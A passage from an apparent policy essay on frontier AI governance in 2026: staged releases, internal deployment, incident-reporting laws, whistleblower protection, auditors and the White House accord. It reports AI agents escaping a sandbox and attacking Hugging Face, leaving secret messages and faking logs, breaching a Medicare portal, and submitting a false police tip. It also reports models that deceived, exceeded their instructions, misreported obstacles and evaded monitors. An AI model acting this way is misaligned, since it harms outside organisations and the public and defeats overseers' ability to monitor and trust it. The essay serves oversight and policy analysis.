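OpenAI combined the first two for Astra. It released the model generally but limited its most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports. It then planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic and Google also reserve their most cyber-capable models or settings for approved users. Restricted access makes particular sense in cybersecurity because the ability to find flaws helps both criminals and the defenders who repair them, and defenders benefit from getting it first.

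Opening access in stages also works as a test. If the first 10,000 real uses produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03 per cent, and a second stage of a million similar uses could bring at most about 300 failures. The company can decide whether it could cope with that many before it opens the second stage. The test only works if the company would notice failures and the early users resemble the later ones. Approved security researchers are not much like criminals, so a first stage limited to them would provide little evidence about misuse, even if it produced no failures.

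On the evidence available to outsiders, OpenAI met its own standard with Astra. It delayed the model, strengthened the safeguards, restricted the most dangerous features and published the results on time. Anyone could check the dates and compare OpenAI's statements from August and September. Customers could see whether the public version refused advanced hacking requests. But outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that the safeguards were strong enough and that it had chosen the approved users well.

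None of these stages is possible with downloadable weights. Before publishing them, a company should therefore modify the model as an attacker would and test the result, because a refusal rate of 91.5 per cent means little once users can retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI ran a similar test in 2025 before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models. It trained the larger one for biological and cyber misuse and found that it still didn't reach the "High" level in OpenAI's framework.

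### Internal use needs its own decision

A company that doesn't release a model avoids giving it to criminals, but may still connect it to its own code, computers and unpublished research. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some staff think the problem can be solved, while others want to stop training new models. Another proposal is to keep future frontier models for internal use and sell outsiders only products built on them, for fields such as science and mathematics.

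OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied more directly: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It added that its responsibility starts in training, that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The employees' accounts are anonymous and outsiders can't compare them with test results, but in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the unreleased models are hard to control.

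Experimental models carried out the Hugging Face attack, which shows why a company can't wait until release to make its safety decision. The statistics apply inside the company too. If 2,000 employees each give a model 50 tasks a day, a failure rate of 0.3 per cent across those 100,000 tasks would mean 300 failures every day. The model may also have an engineer's permissions and be working on its own successor.

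OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the separate checks the company now has for research, internal deployment and external deployment. GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment test before staff could use it. OpenAI also simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. However, a reader also needs the number of flags to judge the remaining danger.

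A decision about internal use should cover which systems the model can reach, who monitors it and who can shut it down. The people monitoring it shouldn't belong to the team that depends on the model to meet a deadline. The company should also give an outside body a short report on any model it uses widely but doesn't release. Otherwise it could avoid publishing a system card by never releasing the model, and its rivals would have to guess how far ahead it was.

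### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 and called it experimental. Within days, anyone with a free account could use it. About three weeks after the launch, Google published a model card (its name for a system card), and critics complained that it contained very little about safety. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments.

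Google held that a model card was due when a model became generally available, and that an experimental release was a way to gather feedback first. This has some merit if the release goes to a few hundred testers, but it is unconvincing when the public can use the model, because calling it experimental doesn't reduce what a user can do with it. Google had also promised in 2023 to publish reports on significant new public releases. A report published three weeks after launch may technically keep that promise, but nobody could use it at launch to decide whether to trust the model.

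Outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had skipped its safety tests, but anyone could confirm the delay by comparing two dates. California's SB 53 now requires a large developer to publish its report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment under the law, so a company might try the "experimental" argument again, though it would struggle to apply it to millions of ordinary users.

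A similar dispute arose in February 2026, when Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that a spokesperson first said the older model's evaluations applied, and later said Google had done additional ones. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, the public used a frontier model for seven days while only its predecessor's model card was available.

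### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had cancelled the release, and OpenAI confirmed this the same day, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond its instructions without checking back. Both faults do the most damage when a model works without human help. OpenAI had expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at such work than GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

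OpenAI met the most important standard, because it acted on a bad result and gave up a product only weeks before launch. It did much less well at publishing evidence for the decision. The public learned about it from a newspaper, and Jain's explanation doesn't include the score the model needed or how far it fell short. The company could have published a one-page card for the cancelled model that listed the failed tests, their results and whether staff would keep using it. This would also have helped other developers look for the same problem.

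GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, 50 days after the cancellation became public. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that it appeared at the same time in ChatGPT Work, the coding tool Codex and OpenAI's service for software developers. OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) that day. The card has a section on internal deployment, and its change log lets readers see whether OpenAI later alters it.

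GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, the last Astra model to pass, on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it was better at evading monitors in some tests. The main findings that Mowshowitz lists from the card don't compare it with GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had rejected partly for deception, so they don't show how much OpenAI had fixed in 50 days.

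### What a higher standard would add

**A minimum testing time** would protect testers from a launch date that someone else has already announced. The period should start when testers receive the version the company means to release, and restart if that version changes substantially. It is hard to say how long the minimum should be. Two months would have been long enough to catch the late discoveries in GPT-4, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra only 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. If only one company waited two months, it would be selling an older model than its rivals, so the rule would work much better if all of them adopted it. Minor updates could have a shorter period.

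**Publication on the day of release** requires the least extra work of these measures, since the company should have finished the analysis before deciding. The release day should be the first day that people outside the company and its testers can use the model, whatever the company calls the release. Some details of attacks have to stay secret until developers have fixed the flaws, but the company can state in the card that it has left them out.

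**A named person who can refuse a release** would make it clear who is responsible. This person shouldn't run the product or earn a bonus when it launches, and only the board should be able to overrule a refusal, in writing. The board could still release the model but would have to take responsibility for the decision, which should answer any objection from companies that one cautious employee could block a valuable product. The appointment would mean little if the person never refused anything, so the company should publish the number of refusals and delays each year.

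**Repeating tests after each material change** requires a definition of "material". A new training run should count, and so should new tools, longer unsupervised work, weaker safeguards or a large jump in scores like Deep Think's. OpenAI's framework for complying with EU and California rules provides for reviewing each model report at least every six months and revising it when capabilities change, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. At the current pace, a new model may replace the old one well before six months pass, so revising the report when capabilities change matters much more. The company needs to write down in advance how large a change must be to count as material, or it will end up deciding in the week of a launch.

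## Reporting incidents and protecting employees who raise concerns

Even careful testing misses some failures, and many of these occur inside the company, where outsiders can't see them. Regulators and the public then depend on the company to report them or on an employee to speak up. They learned of the attack on Hugging Face because Hugging Face noticed it and announced it on 16 July 2026. OpenAI acknowledged five days later that its agents were responsible.

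### What counts as an incident

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
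3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York and Illinois use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The first three kinds of incident require actual harm. A foreign state could copy the weights of a company's best model, and the company wouldn't have to report the theft to California until someone was hurt. As Arnold and Llerena point out, if a law requires reports only after mass harm, the government will learn little from them that it wouldn't already know.

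Only the fourth kind can provide a warning, but a company can dispute each of its three conditions. Arnold and Llerena applied them to the Hugging Face attack soon after it became public. They thought it unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI, because nobody outside the company knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions. The second condition was arguably met, since OpenAI was testing hacking skills and had not designed the test to provoke an escape. (KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the exclusion for tests as covering this one, but the law's text excludes only tests designed to elicit the deception.) The third condition, an increase in catastrophic risk, was the hardest to show, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

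California had decided by 10 August that the attack fell below the threshold. Later that month, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, found that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs, Mission Local reports. Faking a log clearly deceives a monitor, so the case for the first condition is now much stronger. But outsiders learned about the logs only because OpenAI let the investigators in. Arnold and Llerena object that the law gets the order wrong, since a report is supposed to help the state find out whether a model was deceptive.

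### How fast, and to whom

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clock starts when the developer | Discovers the incident | Determines that an incident has occurred | Becomes aware that its model was involved |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours for most incidents | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
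| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in 24-hour cases | Oversight office in the Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

When a reporting deadline starts can matter more than how many days it allows. According to Governor Hochul's memo on the RAISE Act, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), the 72 hours run from the company's "determination" that an incident occurred. If engineers found odd entries in a log on 1 March and concluded on 21 March that a model had faked them, New York's deadline would be 24 March. California's would be 16 March if finding the entries counted as discovery, or 5 April if discovery required concluding that the model had faked them. A company that investigates slowly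 may gain time under either law.

The American reports can be very short. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk, lists the same four items for New York. The EU Code requires more, with updates at least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that.

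Californians won't see the individual reports, because SB 53 exempts them from the state's public-records law. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary each year. The office may share the full reports with the governor, the legislature, state agencies and the federal government. SB 53 doesn't list foreign governments or victims among the recipients.

### Hugging Face

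California's law didn't require a report of this attack, and New York's was not yet in force. The EU Code probably did require one, because OpenAI has signed it and one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public. But the Code's five-day reporting deadline would have made little difference, because Hugging Face had stopped the attack before OpenAI traced it to its own tests, and OpenAI published an account five days after Hugging Face's announcement.

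Notice in May would have been much more useful. OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity then, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website the same month. A regulator who knew this could have asked why the agents could reach the internet, and OpenAI might have blocked that access before about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. This is speculative, because an official might not have read the report. But OpenAI did not have to notify anyone in May under any of the American definitions.

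California has since tried to get the details by other means. The attorney general opened an investigation and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). The state sued on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI officials told the attorney general's office they had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The suit also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one and notified the affected organisations, and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major laboratory has found.

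A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, had already sued OpenAI on 29 September over the same attack, ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports. The non-profit alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. Both suits therefore depend partly on what OpenAI knew before July. The independent investigation can't settle this because it covered only 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had responded.

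### The Medicare portal

The Australian case has the best public timeline because the government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, and emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The company reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

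SB 53 would not have applied, because nobody was hurt and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. The EU Code covers cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear whether it would reach an internal agent's attack on an Australian website. If these deadlines had applied, and had run from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report by these dates:

| Rule | Report due | Days before OpenAI's actual email |
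|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 |
| EU Code, 5 days | 17 August | 24 |
| SB 53, 15 days | 27 August | 14 |

An earlier email would have let the agency repair the flaw sooner, before a criminal found it too. But 54 of the 83 days between the breach and the email had passed by 12 August, and a reporting deadline doesn't help with an incident the company hasn't noticed. To notice incidents sooner, a developer needs to monitor its agents while they work.

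Even a prompt report under these rules would have gone to authorities in California, New York or the European Union, not Australia. OpenAI did write to the agency concerned, but it used an inbox for public tips, and staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach was fair, though part of the delay was within his own government. A named contact in each country would have saved several of those days at almost no cost.

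### The false tip in Philadelphia

Anthropic disclosed on 9 October 2026 that in July its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The company took about two months to find and report this, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

A false tip fits none of the four incident categories in California's SB 53. The model may also fall below the law's compute threshold, since Haiku is Anthropic's line of small models. In that case, the law encourages reports but doesn't require them. The police had marked the tip as spam, so earlier notice would have changed little this time. But if a detective had believed it, two months would have been long enough to investigate an innocent person.

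### A better trigger

In August OpenAI proposed extending SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. As Constantin reports, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The proposal would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare breach, since the agent obtained non-public data. It would not cover the Philadelphia tip, because filling in a public form doesn't involve getting past security.

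Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risk, such as unexpected behaviour, new abilities in biology or hacking, and security failures. They would let an agency adjust the list as it learns. This principle is better, but it leaves companies less certain about what to report and could give the agency more reports than it can review. If a developer reviews a billion agent runs and one in a million looks strange, it has 1,000 incidents. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

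Two tiers of reporting would handle most of this. When a model affects an outsider's systems without permission, or someone steals its weights, the company should tell the victim and the regulator within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect it. The first notice could be one paragraph, with a full account due later, so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the problem. The company could report everything else in a quarterly list that briefly describes each type of event. All three 2026 cases would fall into the first tier, though the false tip would do so only if the rule counts submitting false information as an effect on an outsider's systems.

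Companies will look less carefully for incidents if finding one only brings trouble. Aviation has partly solved this problem. Since 1976, NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, has collected confidential reports of near misses and removed the names. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Arnold and Llerena similarly suggest letting AI companies combine and anonymise some reports. This would work better for minor events than for an attack on a named company, because that company will want to know who did it.

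### OpenAI's exit agreements

Reporting rules depend on the company deciding that something went wrong. Its employees may disagree, but until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements meant that former employees could lose their vested equity if they criticized the company.

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company. They could lose their vested equity, which they had already earned, if they refused to sign or broke the promise. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, said the equity at stake was at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. Within days the company dropped it and began releasing former employees from their promises.

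A threat like this can deter employees even if it is never carried out. For someone with $2 million in equity, even a 5 per cent chance of losing it means an expected loss of $100,000 for speaking up, while the public gets all the benefit. Anthropic, like OpenAI, had included non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements. It acknowledged this in July 2024 and said it would not enforce them.

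In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them signed anonymously. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to:

- drop agreements that forbid criticism about risks
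- set up an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- let staff discuss risks publicly, provided they protect trade secrets
- not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth request is the most contentious, because the employee would decide when the other channels had failed.

### What whistleblower law covers

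| | California: SB 53 | EU: Whistleblower Directive | Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former workers, contractors and suppliers' staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53's safety rules | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, AI security flaws, and serious dangers to the public |
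| To whom | The attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with power to investigate | The company, public authorities and, in limited cases, the public | Regulators, Congress and superiors |

California's SB 53 meets part of the 2024 letter's demands, since it protects reports about a danger even if the company has broken no law. Its protections are also fairly strong for the employees it covers. An employee who sues must show that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the report. A court can step in before the trial, and must consider whether the punishment would deter other employees from raising concerns.

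SB 53's weakness is its definition of who is covered, which gives the least protection to people who come across a danger by accident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the definition. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, had included contractors and unpaid advisers. Under SB 53, an engineer who maintains test servers and notices that agents could reach the internet may not be covered, because managing the risk of critical incidents may not be part of that engineer's job. California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a violation of the law, but before anything escapes there may be no violation to report.

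New York's final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The state's general labour law makes this omission less important because it already protects employees, former employees and many independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An engineer in New York may be better protected in this respect than one in San Francisco.

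### What a working channel needs

Protection should cover everyone who sees a problem, including contractors, data workers and former employees. A developer can extend this protection by contract without waiting for legislation.

SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to share its reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. In 2026, about two months passed between the first irregular activity and the attack, so a quarterly report could have come too late. Urgent reports should go to an independent director or an outside ombudsman the same day.

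California's SB 53 requires the company to send the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action taken. The EU directive requires the company to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months. California's rule is better for urgent dangers, but it should also require the company to give a reason when it decides to do nothing. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the rule for years by sending a monthly message that the matter is "under review".

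Employees need permission to give regulators confidential facts, because they can't explain a problem such as a leaky test environment without describing it. SB 53 voids contracts that stop covered employees from reporting to the attorney general or a federal authority. A company should still say this plainly in its agreements, since few people will risk a lawsuit on their own reading of a statute.

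Outsiders can check some of this if the company publishes its policy. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies, found that only OpenAI had published its whistleblowing policy in full, probably because of the 2024 scandal. A useful policy would also come with yearly figures for reports received, upheld and still open. From 2027 California's attorney general must publish anonymised information about the reports the office has reviewed, but this won't cover reports made only inside a company.

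Public criticism has become easier since 2024. Mission Local reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in 2026 calling for slower development. But that letter expressed an opinion, whereas an employee who knows that a particular safeguard failed still has to decide whether revealing it would break the law. Some people leave instead. Ariel Herbert-Voss, OpenAI's first security hire, told KQED that a focus of the job had been the danger of models hacking their way through the systems they run on, and that the difficulty of defending against it was one reason for leaving to start a company.

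### Trade secrets and security

Companies have good reasons to limit what staff disclose. A description of how agents escaped could help a criminal repeat the attack, and a rival would pay well for details of a training method. An employee may also be wrong, or may be acting out of anger over a missed promotion.

These arguments are much stronger against telling a newspaper than against telling a regulator. Since 2016, US trade-secret law has given immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law. Congress could extend this immunity to people who report serious dangers that are not yet illegal. The regulator would then need to store the material securely, which would burden a small state office. SB 53 restricts access to reports on internal use to officials who need them. Arnold and Llerena, however, worry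 that some state laws keep such reports from the federal officials best able to act on them.

Going public is harder to justify, but ruling it out would leave employees with no recourse when both the company and the regulator do nothing. The EU directive allows it if they fail to act in time or if the public is in imminent danger. A sensible rule for AI would protect an employee who reveals that a safeguard failed, but not one who publishes model weights or working instructions for an attack.

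To stop spies from stealing model weights, a developer records who opens each file, and those records can also identify a whistleblower. If only six people read a failed test result, their manager could probably guess which of them reported it anonymously. The developer can reduce this risk by barring managers from searching access logs to trace a report, and by having its security team record every search. It can also let more staff read the results, though each additional reader is another person a spy could recruit.

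## Outside auditors, embedded evaluators and board committees

Incident reports and whistleblowers reveal problems that someone inside a company has already noticed. Independent reviewers are needed to find other problems and to confirm that a company's account of itself is true. Six companies promised in September 2026 to arrange such reviews, and Anthropic has since given a team of outsiders workspace in its offices. How much the public learns depends on what the reviewers are allowed to see and publish, and on who pays them.

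### What each checker can establish

| Who checks | What they see | What they can establish | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester of a finished model | The model, shortly before release | Whether it shows a dangerous ability or gets around its safeguards | Anything that went wrong during development or internal use |
| Auditor of procedures | Records, systems and staff, for a set period | Whether the company followed its own rules | Whether the rules were good enough |
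| Embedded evaluator | Work in progress | How the company really makes decisions, and whether its documents match them | Whatever staff don't show them |
| Independent board committee | Reports from staff and auditors | Whether managers fixed the problems reported to them | Problems that nobody reported |
| Government institute | Models, and secret intelligence about weapons and attackers | Dangers that private testers can't lawfully study | Anything a company withholds, unless a law compels it to cooperate |

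Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in concluding that embedded evaluators are necessary, because it is preparing to become one, but the Hugging Face case supports that conclusion.

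An auditor of procedures can find a different kind of failure. Suppose a company must run an alignment test before each internal deployment but skipped it in 10 of 200 cases. An auditor who picks 20 records at random has about a two-in-three chance of finding at least one skipped test, and one who picks 60 has about a 97 per cent chance. If the company picks the records, the auditor could read as many as 190 and find none.

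Government institutes have also found problems. Britain's AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute relies on companies' cooperation, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model. A board committee is the only body in the table that can order managers to fix a fault, but it depends on others for all its information.

### The White House accord

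President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, explains, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
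2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the other three layers, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Banks have long organised their risk controls in a similar way. The accord specifies who should check a company more clearly than the earlier joint pledges did, but it creates no legal duty or penalty. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. According to the accord's text, the measures might one day become law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start",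 while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as done.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company then agreed to. (The list names SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns.)

| By | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
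| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping the accord |

There is no deadline for completing an audit, so a company could meet the contract deadline by signing on December 31 and then wait years for the result. The order of the dates is also odd, because the auditor arrives a month before the company must have standards to audit. Each company writes its own standards, so a lax company and a strict one could both pass. ifeng.com (凤凰网) reports that the companies and the government haven't yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must monitor.

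Each company could, with little effort, make the accord much easier to check by naming its auditor, publishing the contract's terms on access and redaction, and setting a date, perhaps 30 June 2027, for publishing the first findings.

### The evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic committed in September to embedding evaluators, a step Amodei wants every frontier developer to take. It announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would attack its models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

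A team from METR followed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also lists SecureBio, which works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and mentions early discussions with Hugging Face and others.

METR's six-member team uses Anthropic's equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says embedded evaluators should be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and speak directly to staff. They can also report incidents.

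Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto, but Anthropic can still require it to remove some sensitive details. The evaluators assess and report, and stopping a training run or a release isn't part of their job. Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. That is true, and it is the main difference between METR and the bank supervisors Amodei cites as a precedent, because a bank can't remove its supervisors. Still, expelling METR would be embarrassing for Anthropic, which gives the arrangement some force.

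Preparing for outside scrutiny had already helped before the team arrived. In July, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, staff found a set that the search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) acknowledges that this set contained a fourth break-in, from January 2026. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

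### A verdict with the evidence removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the fullest example of what deep access can produce. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR saw internal training measurements and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and talked to researchers who could explain them. Anthropic could decline individual requests. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

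Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. The main benchmark analysis gave a speedup of 1.9 times. Different assumptions about how hard the tasks were gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted the data about equally well.

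Readers can't narrow that range for themselves, because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and to list which kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It warned that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers move faster. This is a commercial reason but also a respectable safety reason, since telling one developer how another sped up could make the race between them worse. However, the company making this argument also decides which details it covers. A government institute could read the full version and rule on each disputed redaction, which would protect real secrets without leaving the decision to the company under review.

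### METR's October review

In a review published on 20 October, METR agreed with the conclusion of the misalignment section in Anthropic's August risk report but rejected much of the argument. The section dealt with the danger that models act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic made eight claims in it, including that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment it didn't know about was very unlikely, and that monitoring and other barriers would probably prevent much of the remaining harm. It also listed limitations, including the possibility that models recognised tests more often than it believed.

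In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR took on the review before Anthropic announced its new terms of access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions.

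Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They thought so mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. Limited ability stops being a protection as models improve, so the same argument may fail for a model released a few months later.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods used would reveal a higher risk. Examples that appeared only in the internal version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had read only the public report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring, with no way to discover the error.

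METR published four reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between March and November 2026. The table compares the last three.

| Review | What METR saw | Its view of the conclusion | Main criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research | The February report and some other non-public material | Agreed that the risk was very low | The evidence in the report didn't establish this |
| 20 October: misalignment | The internal version of the August report | Best guess was that the risk was low | The methods couldn't confidently rule out misalignment |
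| 5 November: automated research | The internal August report and extensive other non-public data | Agreed that the risk was low | The models had plausibly crossed an early-warning threshold already |

The May review also found that Anthropic, in summarising a survey of how its staff used the model, had mistakenly counted one missing answer as a "no". METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion based on the report alone. Other evidence, including its own tests of the model, persuaded METR to agree.

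Access hasn't grown steadily from one review to the next. For its review of a 2025 pilot report, METR received an unredacted copy, a critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, written answers and interviews with key employees. A year later, the October reviewers had one document. Anthropic chose the terms of access both times, which is a good reason to settle them in advance.

### What makes an audit credible

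Financial auditing is the obvious comparison, because investors also need to know whether what a company reports about itself is true but can't inspect its financial records.

| Condition | Audit of a listed US company | Outside review of a frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Auditors decide what evidence they need and can withhold a clean opinion if they don't get it | The company can decline requests |
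| Competence | Accountants need a licence, and an oversight board inspects their firms | No licence or inspection |
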